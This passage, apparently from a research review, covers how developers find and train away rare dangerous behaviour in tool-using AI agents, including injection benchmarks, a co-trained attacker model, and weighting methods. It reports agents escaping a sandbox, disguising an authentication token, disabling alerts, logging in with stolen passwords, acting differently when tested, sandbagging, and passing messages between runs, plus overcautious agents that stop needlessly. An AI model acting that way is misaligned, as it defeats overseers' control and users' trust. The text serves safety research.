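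| Qwen3-8B, with attacks | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |

Training improved both safety and usefulness, but the attacks account for only part of the gain in safety. For Qwen3-8B on ToolHazard's test, most of that gain came from training without attacks. Adding attacks improved safety by another 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 87 test tasks. On AgentDojo, the adversarial environments produced most of the gain. Training without attacks made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, more vulnerable on ToolHazard's test, perhaps because an agent that follows instructions better also follows injected ones better. Mou and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the original Qwen3-4B resisted attacks better than some stronger models.

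Resistance to some styles of attack transferred only weakly to others. When Qwen3-8B trained on three of the six styles, attacks in the other three succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 28.8% after training without attacks and 37.2% for the original model.

None of these failures is rare. GPT-5 carried out the injected task 1.2% of the time with the weakest style of attack and 59.1% with the strongest. Three students judged the test tasks themselves and agreed with the check functions in over 95% of cases. This level of agreement is enough for failures this common, but not for an event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes. Mou and colleagues describe ToolHazard as a stress test, not an estimate of risk in production.

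### Training the attacker and the agent together

ToolHazard's attacks stay the same while the agent improves. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) instead trains an attacker alongside the agent, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The attacker receives a scenario, a harmful aim and a list of tools. It writes a user's request, revises the tool descriptions where useful, and writes the tools' replies. Before this joint training begins, the attacker learns from about 10,000 hostile and 10,000 harmless examples, so that its tasks make sense.

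The agent attempts each task K times. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges every episode twice, giving +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the request. A safe refusal counts as completion if the whole request is harmful. The rewards are

R_D = R_safety + R_utility

R_A = −(average of R_D over the K episodes)

where R_D is the agent's reward for an episode and R_A is the attacker's reward for a task. The table compares the original model with an agent trained against a fixed attacker and one trained against an attacker that kept learning. The last two rows measure planning in simulated households and ordinary function calls.

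| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attacks succeeded | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attacks succeeded | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| BFCL-V3, accuracy | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |

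A learning attacker helped most with harmful requests and broader safety tests. A fixed attacker was nearly as good for the prompt injections in AgentDojo. The agent also completed more tasks under attack, so its safety gains did not come from refusing more.

The attacker can increase its reward by making tasks impossible, a weakness that PAIRED was designed to avoid. If the legitimate part of a task is impossible and the agent stays safe, both get 0. If the agent completes the task safely, the attacker gets −2. The attacker can also gain reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, for instance by writing tasks in which careful behaviour looks unsafe.

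Wang and colleagues partly counteract this by weighting each task according to how much the agent's rewards vary:

wᵢ = 1 + λ · (σᵢ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the agent's K rewards on task i, σ̄ is the average of these over the tasks written from the same starting material, and λ sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose the agent always gets −2 on one task, always gets +2 on another, and gets −2 half the time and +2 half the time on a third. With λ = 0.5, the third task has a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.75. But the attacker's reward for the third task is exactly average, so that task's GRPO advantage is zero whatever its weight. The attacker still learns, though less strongly, to write tasks on which the agent always fails. Under PAIRED, the adversary would get no reward for such a task if the antagonist failed at it too.

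The agent's planning improved, so impossible tasks evidently did not dominate. Without the weighting, attacks on Agent-SafetyBench succeeded 22.9% of the time, and the agent completed 36.7% of ALFWorld tasks. Weighting only the attacker's updates gave the lowest attack success rate, 14.1%, but ALFWorld task completion fell to 29.1%.

It is harder to tell whether the attacker kept finding new failures or settled on a few. Wang and colleagues tested attackers and agents from different stages of training against one another on 100 held-out starting points. The initial attacker succeeded against the original agent 55.8% of the time, and the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time. Against the final agent, the final attacker's success rate fell to 49.8%. Agents from later stages resisted every attacker better, so they had not forgotten old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

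The final attacker also did better than the initial one against models it had not trained with. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5, so it had learned more than a weakness specific to Qwen3-8B. But an attacker that used one persuasive formula for every task could produce the same numbers. Each starting point fixes the scenario and the harmful aim, which ensures some variety of subject, but the attacker can still reuse one method because the reward does not fall when it repeats a trick. Counting the different sequences of tool calls at each stage, as Zhou and colleagues did for their red-teamer, would show whether the attacks had narrowed. A developer could also track how the successes are spread over the 13 subtypes of attack in AgentSafeEvo's training data.

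### Overstepping in ordinary work

Both generators mostly confront the agent with hostile or misleading content, but many of the incidents developers reported in 2026 involved no attacker. In one that OpenAI describes, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. The agents that escaped the sandbox and disguised the authentication token were also trying to do their assigned work.

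Some of AgentSafeEvo's subtypes come closer to this. In one, a tool's description presents broad access or reduced oversight as a normal setting. In another, the agent acts on outdated information without checking it. However, the agent's instructions forbid it from asking the user for confirmation or clarification, which rules out one of the safest responses to a locked folder. The agent is left to complete the permitted work and report what it couldn't do.

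Training against injections could make overstepping worse. ToolHazard rewards an agent for ignoring instructions that appear in tool responses, but in real use those responses also contain legitimate warnings, such as a notice not to change a table during an audit. An agent that learned to ignore all such text would do well on ToolHazard but would also change the table despite the notice. The training tasks should therefore include both warnings the agent has to obey and instructions it has to ignore.

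A generator for ordinary work would change the environment's state instead of adding hostile text. It could let a permission expire, make a validation check fail for no good reason, or require a form whose last value isn't in any of the files. ToolHazard's programs could support this, but its checks cover only the final state. An agent that reads a locked file with a colleague's password can leave the same final state as one that asked for access. To catch this, the program would have to log every tool call, and the check would have to search the log.

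The reward would need to change too. Under ToolHazard's formula, an agent that breaks the rule and finishes the task would get 0, the same as one that stops. AgentSafeEvo's reward also scores these two outcomes equally. This does little harm with injections, because following them rarely helps with the user's task. In ordinary work, though, breaking the rule is often the quickest way to finish, and an agent that hasn't found the safe route has no reason to prefer stopping. Making the penalty for breaking the rule larger than the task reward would give stopping the higher score.

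OpenAI's auditor agents already vary ordinary tasks to find such failures. The company's fixed tests for GPT-6.2 also check whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions or conceal obstacles from the user. Fixed tests are useful for comparing models, but training needs a steady supply of new environments.

### Hazards late in an episode

ToolHazard ranks possible hiding places for injections by how soon the agent reads them, earliest first, because early injections succeed more often. This is sensible for episodes of 15 steps, but it leaves out the failures that make long episodes dangerous. An agent may have forgotten a restriction from step 5 by the time it reaches step 3,000, or it may try a stolen password only after two hours of failed attempts.

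Writing a late hazard into a program is easy, but the agent may never reach it. If the agent has an 80% chance of staying on the path to the hazard at each of ten points, only about 11% of episodes will get there. The generator can instead run the harmless task, save the state at step 2,000, insert the hazard and restart the agent from that state.

The inserted hazard has to fit the agent's history. If the agent listed the contents of a folder at step 100 and found no password file, a file that appears at step 2,001 with last year's date will look suspicious. Restarting the episode also can't show whether the hazard would have changed the agent's behaviour during the first 2,000 steps.

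### Realism and evaluation awareness

An agent can recognise a test by clues other than a misdated file. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which nine models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agent transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models mentioned clues such as formatting and synthetic web pages.

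According to OpenAI, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Adversarial environments are especially easy to recognise because the hazard itself is a clue. For example, an environment might place a colleague's password next to the one folder the agent can't open, which few real offices would do.

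*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. It found that OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in production than in tests, and the gap appeared in all six models. Researchers have usually worried about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is in a test.

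Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the agents' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test episodes and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the test was for. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction will presumably ignore it and consider this the safe choice.

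An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The models' beliefs about the purpose can therefore change the result. They may not explain the whole gap, because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the real warnings may have been easier to recognise or obey.

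A generated environment can make an agent look more dangerous or safer than it is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that models may also distort results by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

An agent trained in recognisable environments may learn a rule that it applies only in tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about how an environment is graded or supervised, which they call metagaming. They report that it increased during reinforcement learning for capabilities in o3 and later models, including in games and in tests unrelated to safety. More training in artificial environments might increase metagaming further.

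Developers can make environments more realistic by starting from real work. According to Business Standard, Anthropic bases some of its scenarios on transcripts of internal use and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often when continuing recorded conversations as in real use, which was not true of conventional tests. There is weaker evidence that ToolHazard's environments are realistic. They have about as many tools and state variables as AgentDojo's, but AgentDojo is also a simulation.

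Adding a hazard to a recorded episode can make it look artificial again. To check, a developer can run the agent with and without the hazard and compare how often its reasoning mentions a test. If the figure rises from 10% to 60%, the hazard is making the episode look like a test. This method catches only suspicions that the model states, and Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

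Comparing behaviour directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids that problem, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production. Rare events provide too few real cases to compare, but agents encounter warnings and locked files every day, and a developer can compare how they respond to those. Suppose agents ignore 3% of warnings in the generated environments and 1% in production. The environments then overstate this kind of disobedience threefold, but the developer still doesn't know whether the same factor applies to password theft that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

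## Turning found events into training updates

Altered agents, saved states, red-teamers and generated environments all give the developer recordings of dangerous episodes. Suppose there are 100 recordings, and the agent logs in with a colleague's password in each. In reinforcement learning, the developer can penalise these logins in proportion to how often they would naturally occur, or more heavily. The developer can also write down what the agent should have done and train the agent to imitate it, or train the agent to prefer safe continuations over dangerous ones from the same starting point.

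The evidence on weighting events comes from short texts and small simulated worlds. The studies of rewards and of how long safety training lasts use agents with tools, but on short tasks. The only evidence from long episodes is OpenAI's account, which gives no numbers.

### Importance-weighted updates

The policy gradient is an average over the agent's own episodes. If the episodes come from an altered agent μ, multiplying and dividing by μ(τ), as for the event probability, gives

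∇J(θ) = E_μ[ w(τ) · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ], with w(τ) = π_θ(τ)/μ(τ)

This is the same gradient as before, so training still aims at the agent's average reward in ordinary work.

Suppose the event occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes with the original agent and 1 in 10 with the altered one, and the two agents otherwise behave alike. An episode with the event has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and an episode without it has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A batch of 1,024 episodes from the altered agent contains about 102 events with a combined weight of about 0.1. Sampling directly from the original agent would give about 0.1 events per batch on average, each with a weight of 1, so the average safety update is equally small with either method.

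The update is much less noisy, however. With equal weights, the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the number of events in the batch, so it rises from about 0.32 to about 10. Every batch now produces a small update in the right direction, rather than nine batches producing none and a tenth producing a large one.

The developer has to recompute the weights as training changes π_θ, and can't simply feed the altered agent's episodes into GRPO. GRPO's objective, which Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write out in full, already contains a ratio r for each token, the current policy's probability divided by the sampling policy's. For a token with advantage A, it uses

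min( r · A, clip(r) · A )

where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for some small ε. If the altered agent made the forbidden command 1,000 times as likely, r is about 0.001 at the token where the command begins. With a negative A, the smaller of the two terms is (1 − ε) · A, a constant, and its gradient is zero. The forbidden command would get no correction, while the harmless tokens around it, where r is close to 1, would still get theirs. The developer therefore has to apply the importance weight outside the clipped ratio.

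### Deliberate oversampling

Leaving out the weights changes the training objective, so dangerous episodes count for more than their frequency warrants. The table shows three choices for the same batch.

| Choice | Weight of an episode with the event | Weight of a clean episode | Influence of an event, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 0.001 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Partial correction | 0.01 | 1.11 | 10 |
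| No correction | 1 | 1 | about 1,100 |

The last choice is similar to making the penalty 1,100 times as large. Under direct sampling, a penalty that large would only have made the rare updates bigger, but with 102 events in every batch, the developer gets a large and steady signal. If one event could cost millions of dollars, this may be closer to what the developer wants than the original objective. But the agent also gives up more ordinary usefulness to avoid each event, for example by stopping at every locked folder.

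The effect of training on extra events also depends on how the developer obtained them. If the developer oversamples dangerous tasks, the agent still chooses its own actions, so the penalty fades as it stops misbehaving. If the developer instead trains on a fixed set of recordings from an altered agent without importance weights, each pass pushes down the log-probability of the same actions, even after the agent has become very unlikely to take them. This can damage the model's other behaviour.

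RePULSe, a method that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced, combines ordinary training with a search that keeps up with the model. A second model learns to produce outputs that are bad but that the first model might still write. The update is

∇E[R] − α · E_σ[ ∇ log π_θ(τ) ]

where σ is a distribution concentrated on low-reward outputs and α sets the strength of the extra term. If σ is the model's own distribution restricted to outputs with the event, the average in the second term is exactly ∇ log p. This follows from the earlier result that ∇p equals p times the average gradient of the episodes with the event. An ordinary penalty weakens in proportion to p, but this term doesn't, because on a logarithmic scale going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 is worth as much as going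 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

In practice, Zhao and colleagues mostly used a smoother σ, proportional to π_θ(τ) · e^(−βR(τ)), so that the second model can learn even when no output in the batch is bad enough to count as an event. They also trained that model to produce as many kinds of bad output as possible, since training on only one kind would teach the first model little about the others.

In the clearest test of RePULSe, DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" by at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered this probability but then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept lowering it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe had the same number of samples as the other methods but made only half as many updates, because it used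 half its samples for the search.

### Objectives that stress bad outcomes

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning builds the extra weight into the objective. The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward in the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α = E[ R | R ≤ q_α ]

Here q_α is the reward that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. The usual algorithm runs a batch of episodes and trains only on the worst ones.

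With α at 5%, an event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 episodes makes up 0.2% of the tail, so it has 20 times its usual influence. But only about one in ten batches of 1,024 episodes contains such an event. In the other batches, the 51 episodes that the algorithm keeps are ordinary failures. If these all earn zero, their rewards equal q_α, so the difference R − q_α that multiplies each gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from that batch. Setting α to 0.01% would focus training on the event, but then a batch would contain only 0.1 tail episodes on average.

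Training only on the worst episodes can cause what *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls "blindness to success". In the paper's Guarded Maze, a short path to the goal leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. An agent that meets the guard loses an average of 32 points, twice the value of the goal. The long path is safer, but in nearly all of the worst 5% of episodes, the agent either met the guard or never reached the goal. An algorithm that trains only on those episodes therefore gets no examples of the long path succeeding.

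Their remedy, CeSoR, trains on all episodes at first and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also learns which conditions are risky, samples those more often, and corrects for this with importance weights. They prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient by at least a factor of 1/α. In a driving test, an agent trained on average reward had an accident, one trained with standard CVaR stayed too far behind the car in front, and CeSoR's agent kept a reasonable distance. *Return Capping* (2025) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) address the waste by letting good episodes contribute to training too. That speeds up learning, but it doesn't add events to a batch that has none.

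Sabbaghi and colleagues use a smoother objective, the entropic risk:

J_λ = −λ · log E[ e^(−R/λ) ]

Each episode's influence is proportional to e^(−R/λ). If the event lowers R by 7λ, an episode containing it has about 1,100 times the influence of a clean one, the same as with uncorrected oversampling in the example. The second term of RePULSe has the same gradient as this objective, up to a constant factor, when β = 1/λ. The sampling differs, because RePULSe searches for bad outputs, while Sabbaghi and colleagues only reweight the ones that turn up.

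With a constraint, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty. The developer sets a limit δ on the event probability, and the algorithm maximizes task reward within that limit, raising the penalty when the estimated probability exceeds δ and lowering it otherwise. Suppose δ is 1 in 100,000 and the true probability is 1 in 10,000. With direct sampling, nine in ten batches contain no event, and after each of these the algorithm lowers the penalty even though the true probability is ten times the limit. The weighted batch with 102 events would estimate the probability to within about 10%, which is accurate enough to adjust the penalty in the right direction.

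### Rare events in the environment

Raising the rate of a rare event in a simulator and correcting for the change is an old idea. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed link in a computer network. Its weights are ε/ε̂ after an event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise, where ε is the true rate and ε̂ is the simulator's rate. These formulas give the weights of 0.001 and 1.11 in the example. The simulator's rate starts at one half and moves towards the event's share of the expected reward or cost in each state. An event that accounts for 30% of the expected cost would therefore occur about 30% of the time in the simulator.

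Their method evaluates a fixed policy and requires a known ε. Later researchers extended it to training. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) learn which environment settings to oversample to minimize noise in the policy gradient while keeping it correct on average. *FIRE* (2022) applies the 2008 weights to Q-learning for failures in edge computing. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses evaluation again and treats the environment as an adversary that learns to cause the event, which allows much larger sets of states.

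For a language-model agent, an expired permission or a broken tool is an event of this kind, but stealing a password is the agent's own choice. The developer can make expired permissions common, let the unaltered agent decide what to do, and weight the episodes by the true rate of expired permissions, which has to come from records of real use.

### Showing the agent a safe alternative

Supervised training can show the agent what to do, while a penalty only shows it what to avoid. The developer cuts each of the 100 recordings just before the login, has a person or a stronger model write a safe continuation, such as asking the administrator for access, and trains the agent to imitate it. Even one recording gives a usable example. Training covers only the new tokens, so it doesn't penalize the harmless steps before the cut.

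Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both branches. For a safe episode τ⁺ and a dangerous one τ⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π_θ(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺) − log π_θ(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function (no longer a distribution), π_ref is the model before this training, and β controls how close the new model stays to it. If both episodes branch from the same saved state, their shared history contributes equally to the two terms and cancels. Even with 3,000 shared steps, the update depends only on what the agent does after the branch.

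Most published tests on agents use whole episodes rather than branches. Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS, their rubric-based method, with other ways of training on whole episodes. They trained one model to imitate safe episodes by Gemini 2.5 Flash and another with DPO on the best and worst of 12 responses to each task. They also tried GRPO with two simpler rewards, a rule about tool use and refusals and a guard model's yes-or-no verdict. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. The injection column shows how often the agent obeyed instructions hidden in tool responses.

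| Training | Average risk | Injections obeyed | Function calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 5.5% | 83.7% |
| Imitating safe episodes | 39.1% | 21.9% | 57.6% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| GRPO, guard model | 26.0% | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| GRPO, simple rule | 24.2% | 2.3% | 80.8% |
| GRPO, RUBAS rubric | 15.9% | 0.1% | 79.5% |

Imitation reduced the average risk but made the agent four times as likely to obey a hidden instruction. Loye and colleagues suspect that the model copied surface patterns of safe behaviour. DPO used a fixed set of preference pairs from the original model, so the pairs matched the agent less well as it changed. After DPO, the other two models tested could hardly call tools.

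### Rubrics and step-level feedback

RUBAS replaces the single verdict with a checklist. GPT-5.1 writes criteria for each task under four headings (tool choice, tool inputs, final response and helpfulness), for example that the agent must call a certain tool. Program code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a judge model decides. Each heading gets a score rᵢ between −1 and 1, and the reward is their weighted average:

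R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An episode that runs out of tokens gets −0.5. An episode with no reasoning before the final response loses 0.6, because the agent could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by skipping its reasoning.

The advantage over simpler rewards was smaller on other models. For Qwen3-14B, average risk was 24.8% with the rubric and 26.4% with the simple rule. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the rubric lowered average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, while the simpler rewards broke the model.

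Loye and colleagues also removed one heading at a time. Removing the response criteria lowered the safety score by 12 points, and removing the tool criteria lowered it by 5.7. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy on function calls by 3.8, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have preferred the less useful agent.

A rubric could help with rare events because its criteria can cover the steps that come before them. For example, a group of 16 episodes might contain no password thefts but five cases where the agent opened the note with the password without needing to. A criterion about opening the note would give that group a training signal, and an agent that opens such notes less often should steal fewer passwords. Nobody has tested this on failures as rare as 1 in 10,000, and it can't help when no such step comes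 before the theft.

RUBAS still gives one reward to the whole episode, so the reward doesn't identify which step was wrong. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a second model to explain why individual actions in long tool-using tasks are right or wrong, and uses its critiques to build training data for the agent. *AHEAD* (2026) gives the agent corrective hints at the steps where it went wrong. In one experiment, the average episode fell from 46.8 steps before training to 23.8 afterwards, compared with 31.2 after plain GRPO, apparently because the agent wasted fewer actions after a mistake. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average success rate rose only from 81.4% to 82.9%, and on two of the six kinds of task it fell by 16 and 23 points. Both methods address ordinary errors, which are common enough to learn from.

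### The remedies OpenAI reported in July 2026

After an OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox and disguised an authentication token, the company turned the failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations. It says improving the model on these evaluations made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long rollouts, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

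The second remedy suits rare events. An agent may post something in public against instructions only once in thousands of episodes, but it may forget a harmless instruction, such as a file name or a date format, in one of every ten, so a developer can measure and reward how well it remembers instructions in every batch. But this training would do little for an agent that remembers a restriction and evades it, as the agent that disguised the token did.

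OpenAI did not publish a number for either effect. When it replayed earlier incidents with its new monitoring, the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Without the number of episodes, we can't use that to put an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. We also can't separate the effect of training from that of the monitor, which can pause a session before any harm occurs.

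### Training against an estimated probability

All these methods need recordings of the event or of something close to it. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the event's probability and train the agent to lower the estimate.

The post *Online Learning 2* describes an early version, proposed by Jessica Taylor. A learner tries out several policies in a phase where catastrophes do no harm, then must pick one. A policy's payoff is its reward minus a penalty, which is its catastrophic risk divided by the risk tolerance τ. If τ is one in a million, a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe gets a penalty of a million points, and the learner needs an enormous number of ordinary trials to find the best policy.

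Taylor's learner instead has a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy. The guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least a fixed fraction of that input's probability under the true distribution of dangerous inputs. The learner draws inputs from the guess, corrects for sampling from the guess, and caps the penalty. The post proves that a nearly optimal policy under the capped payoff is also nearly optimal under the original one. The number of trials then depends on the quality of the guess instead of on 1/τ.

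The post acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to find. The search bound in red-teaming has the same requirement, and it fails if the search never tries some dangerous situation. The proof also assumes that some policy carries no catastrophic risk and that the trial phase is harmless. The second assumption would fail for an agent that can escape its simulator.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* tries to do without dangerous inputs. In adversarial training, a red team finds bad inputs and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause harm. This can fail because users may later find other bad inputs, attackers may search harder than the red team did, or the model may behave well only when it suspects that it is in training. A model that behaves well for this last reason would still occasionally make a mistake, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. No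 search would find that input, but an estimate of the probability of a mistake might distinguish the model from a harmless one.

ARC bases its estimates on the model's internal workings. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ without needing an example of the catastrophe. In one version, ARC models the inputs as a normal distribution and approximates how that distribution changes from layer to layer. The red team chooses the input distribution with the highest estimated risk, and the developer trains the model to reduce that risk.

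So far these methods have not outperformed importance sampling. But as ARC points out, if the estimate itself comes from importance sampling, lowering it by gradient descent amounts to adversarial training on the inputs found, so the new approach offers something different only when the estimate needs no examples. Training may also exploit the estimator's errors. In the example with 20 features, the model could lower the estimate by making each feature rarer while making them more likely to occur together, and the true risk might not change. (Training a model to fail predictably, as Schwarzer and Niekum do, targets a different number, the error of the forecast.)

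### Whether safety training lasts

Developers usually continue to train an agent after fixing its failures. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models first for safety and then for helpfulness, using DPO on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One is to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, with no new dose specified. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked the user afterward.

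Plaut measures how much of the gain survives:

persistence = (S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. Plaut tested the models on tasks they had not trained on and used a different judge from the one that had scored the training data.

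The study doesn't rule out that the safety gains lasted only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. It also covers only one benchmark, one training method, and failures that were common at the start.

Even if 84% of the reduction from safety training survived, a rare event could become much more likely again. Suppose safety training lowers the event's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If 84% of that reduction survives, the probability rises to about 1 in 59,000, which is about 17 times what it was after the safety training.

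Chat models lose more safety in later training. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety scores fell further the more a model moved from its starting point, though larger models lost less. Their entropic risk objective is meant to prevent this loss. They derived it by looking for the policy that keeps the highest reward under the worst later change of a limited size, and the resulting objective gives extra weight to bad outputs. Models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning than models trained with GRPO. One study defines safety as refusing harmful requests and the other as care with legitimate ones, so their results don't contradict each other.

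### Overcaution

Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, and the relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77). Training on both safety and helpfulness at once followed the same trade-off, even though the training data included episodes that scored well on both, such as ones where the agent used its tools to find out what was safe and then acted. The combined training had fewer usable pairs than the other runs, which may partly explain why it didn't improve on the trade-off.

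On this benchmark, an agent that asks the user before acting gets full marks for safety and two out of three for helpfulness. In an episode of 5,000 steps, an agent that stops to ask at every uncertainty would be nearly useless, and its user might start approving requests without reading them. A developer should therefore measure how often the agent stops on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as opening a locked folder that it has permission to open. An average over all ordinary work could hide a large increase in stops on these tasks.

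### Removing a behaviour or one version of it

The agent in the earlier example leaks a password openly by email in 1 in 20,000 episodes and hidden in a program in another 1 in 20,000. Suppose all 100 recordings show email leaks, and training on them stops these leaks completely. If half of the episodes that would have ended in an email leak now end in a hidden one, the total leak rate falls only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 13,000. A test on the recorded situations that checks only for emails would still give a perfect result.

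Rerunning the altered agent that produced the recordings wouldn't reveal this either, since it mostly sends emails. The developer would have to build a new altered agent from the repaired one, using a training score that rewards any leak. RePULSe does something like this continuously, because its second model keeps learning as the first one changes.

A stricter test holds back whole families of failure from training. The developer sorts the found events by mechanism, trains on some groups, such as stolen passwords and disabled checks, and tests on another, such as deleted data. If the agent deletes data in 30% of the test situations before training and 28% afterwards, it has learned two specific rules and probably little about staying within its permissions. Plaut's test was less strict because its tasks, though new, came from the same benchmark. In Loye and colleagues' comparison, one family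 got worse under imitation while the average improved, and ToolHazard found only weak transfer between styles of attack. Loye and colleagues warn that RUBAS may still fail on attacks outside the categories it was trained on.

Good results on a held-out family don't show whether training has removed the tendency or only suppressed it. A developer can learn more by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired agent on harmless work and measuring how quickly the event returns. If a few hundred ordinary examples bring it back, the training only suppressed it. If it does not return, that is better evidence of a lasting change, at least for the kinds of further training the developer has tried.

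## How the cost grows with horizon and capability

A developer has to run more episodes to find out whether a repair has lasted, and the cost of each one depends on how long the agent works. The costs and model comparisons below come mostly from agents that use tools, usually in simulated settings. The evidence on how the estimation methods scale still comes mainly from short texts.

### A cost model

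Let n be the number of test episodes, T the horizon, c the average cost of a step, and j the cost of judging one episode. A test then costs

C = F + n · (T · c + j)

F covers one-off costs, such as building a simulated office or training an altered agent. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/p episodes without the event to show that its probability is below p. How much the horizon matters depends on which quantity the developer wants to bound.

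| Aim | Horizon 100 | Horizon 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At most one episode in 10,000 contains the event | 30,000 episodes, 3 million steps | 30,000 episodes, 300 million steps |
| At most one event per million steps, at a constant rate | 30,000 episodes, 3 million steps | 300 episodes, 3 million steps |

The first aim makes sense if users submit as many tasks as before and each task gets longer. The second makes sense if the agent does the same total work in fewer, longer episodes. But the second aim is a much weaker guarantee for any one episode, since at 10,000 steps it allows nearly 1% of episodes to contain the event.

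The second row also has less task variety, which the table doesn't show. If one task in 10,000 always produces the event, 300 episodes on different tasks have a 97% chance of missing it, compared with 5% for 30,000 episodes.

Both rows assume that episodes are independent, but agents can break that assumption. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, OpenAI reported that models in training had used an internal software repository to pass messages between separate runs. OpenAI warned that such messages could undermine the independence of training and evaluation examples. If one agent's discovery spreads to 1,000 others, the developer learns much less from their episodes than from 1,000 independent ones.

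If a single event is enough to reject an agent, the developer can stop the test at the first one. An agent with an event probability of 1 in 1,000 would fail after about 1,000 episodes on average. Only an agent safe enough to pass needs all 30,000, so tests require more episodes as agents improve.

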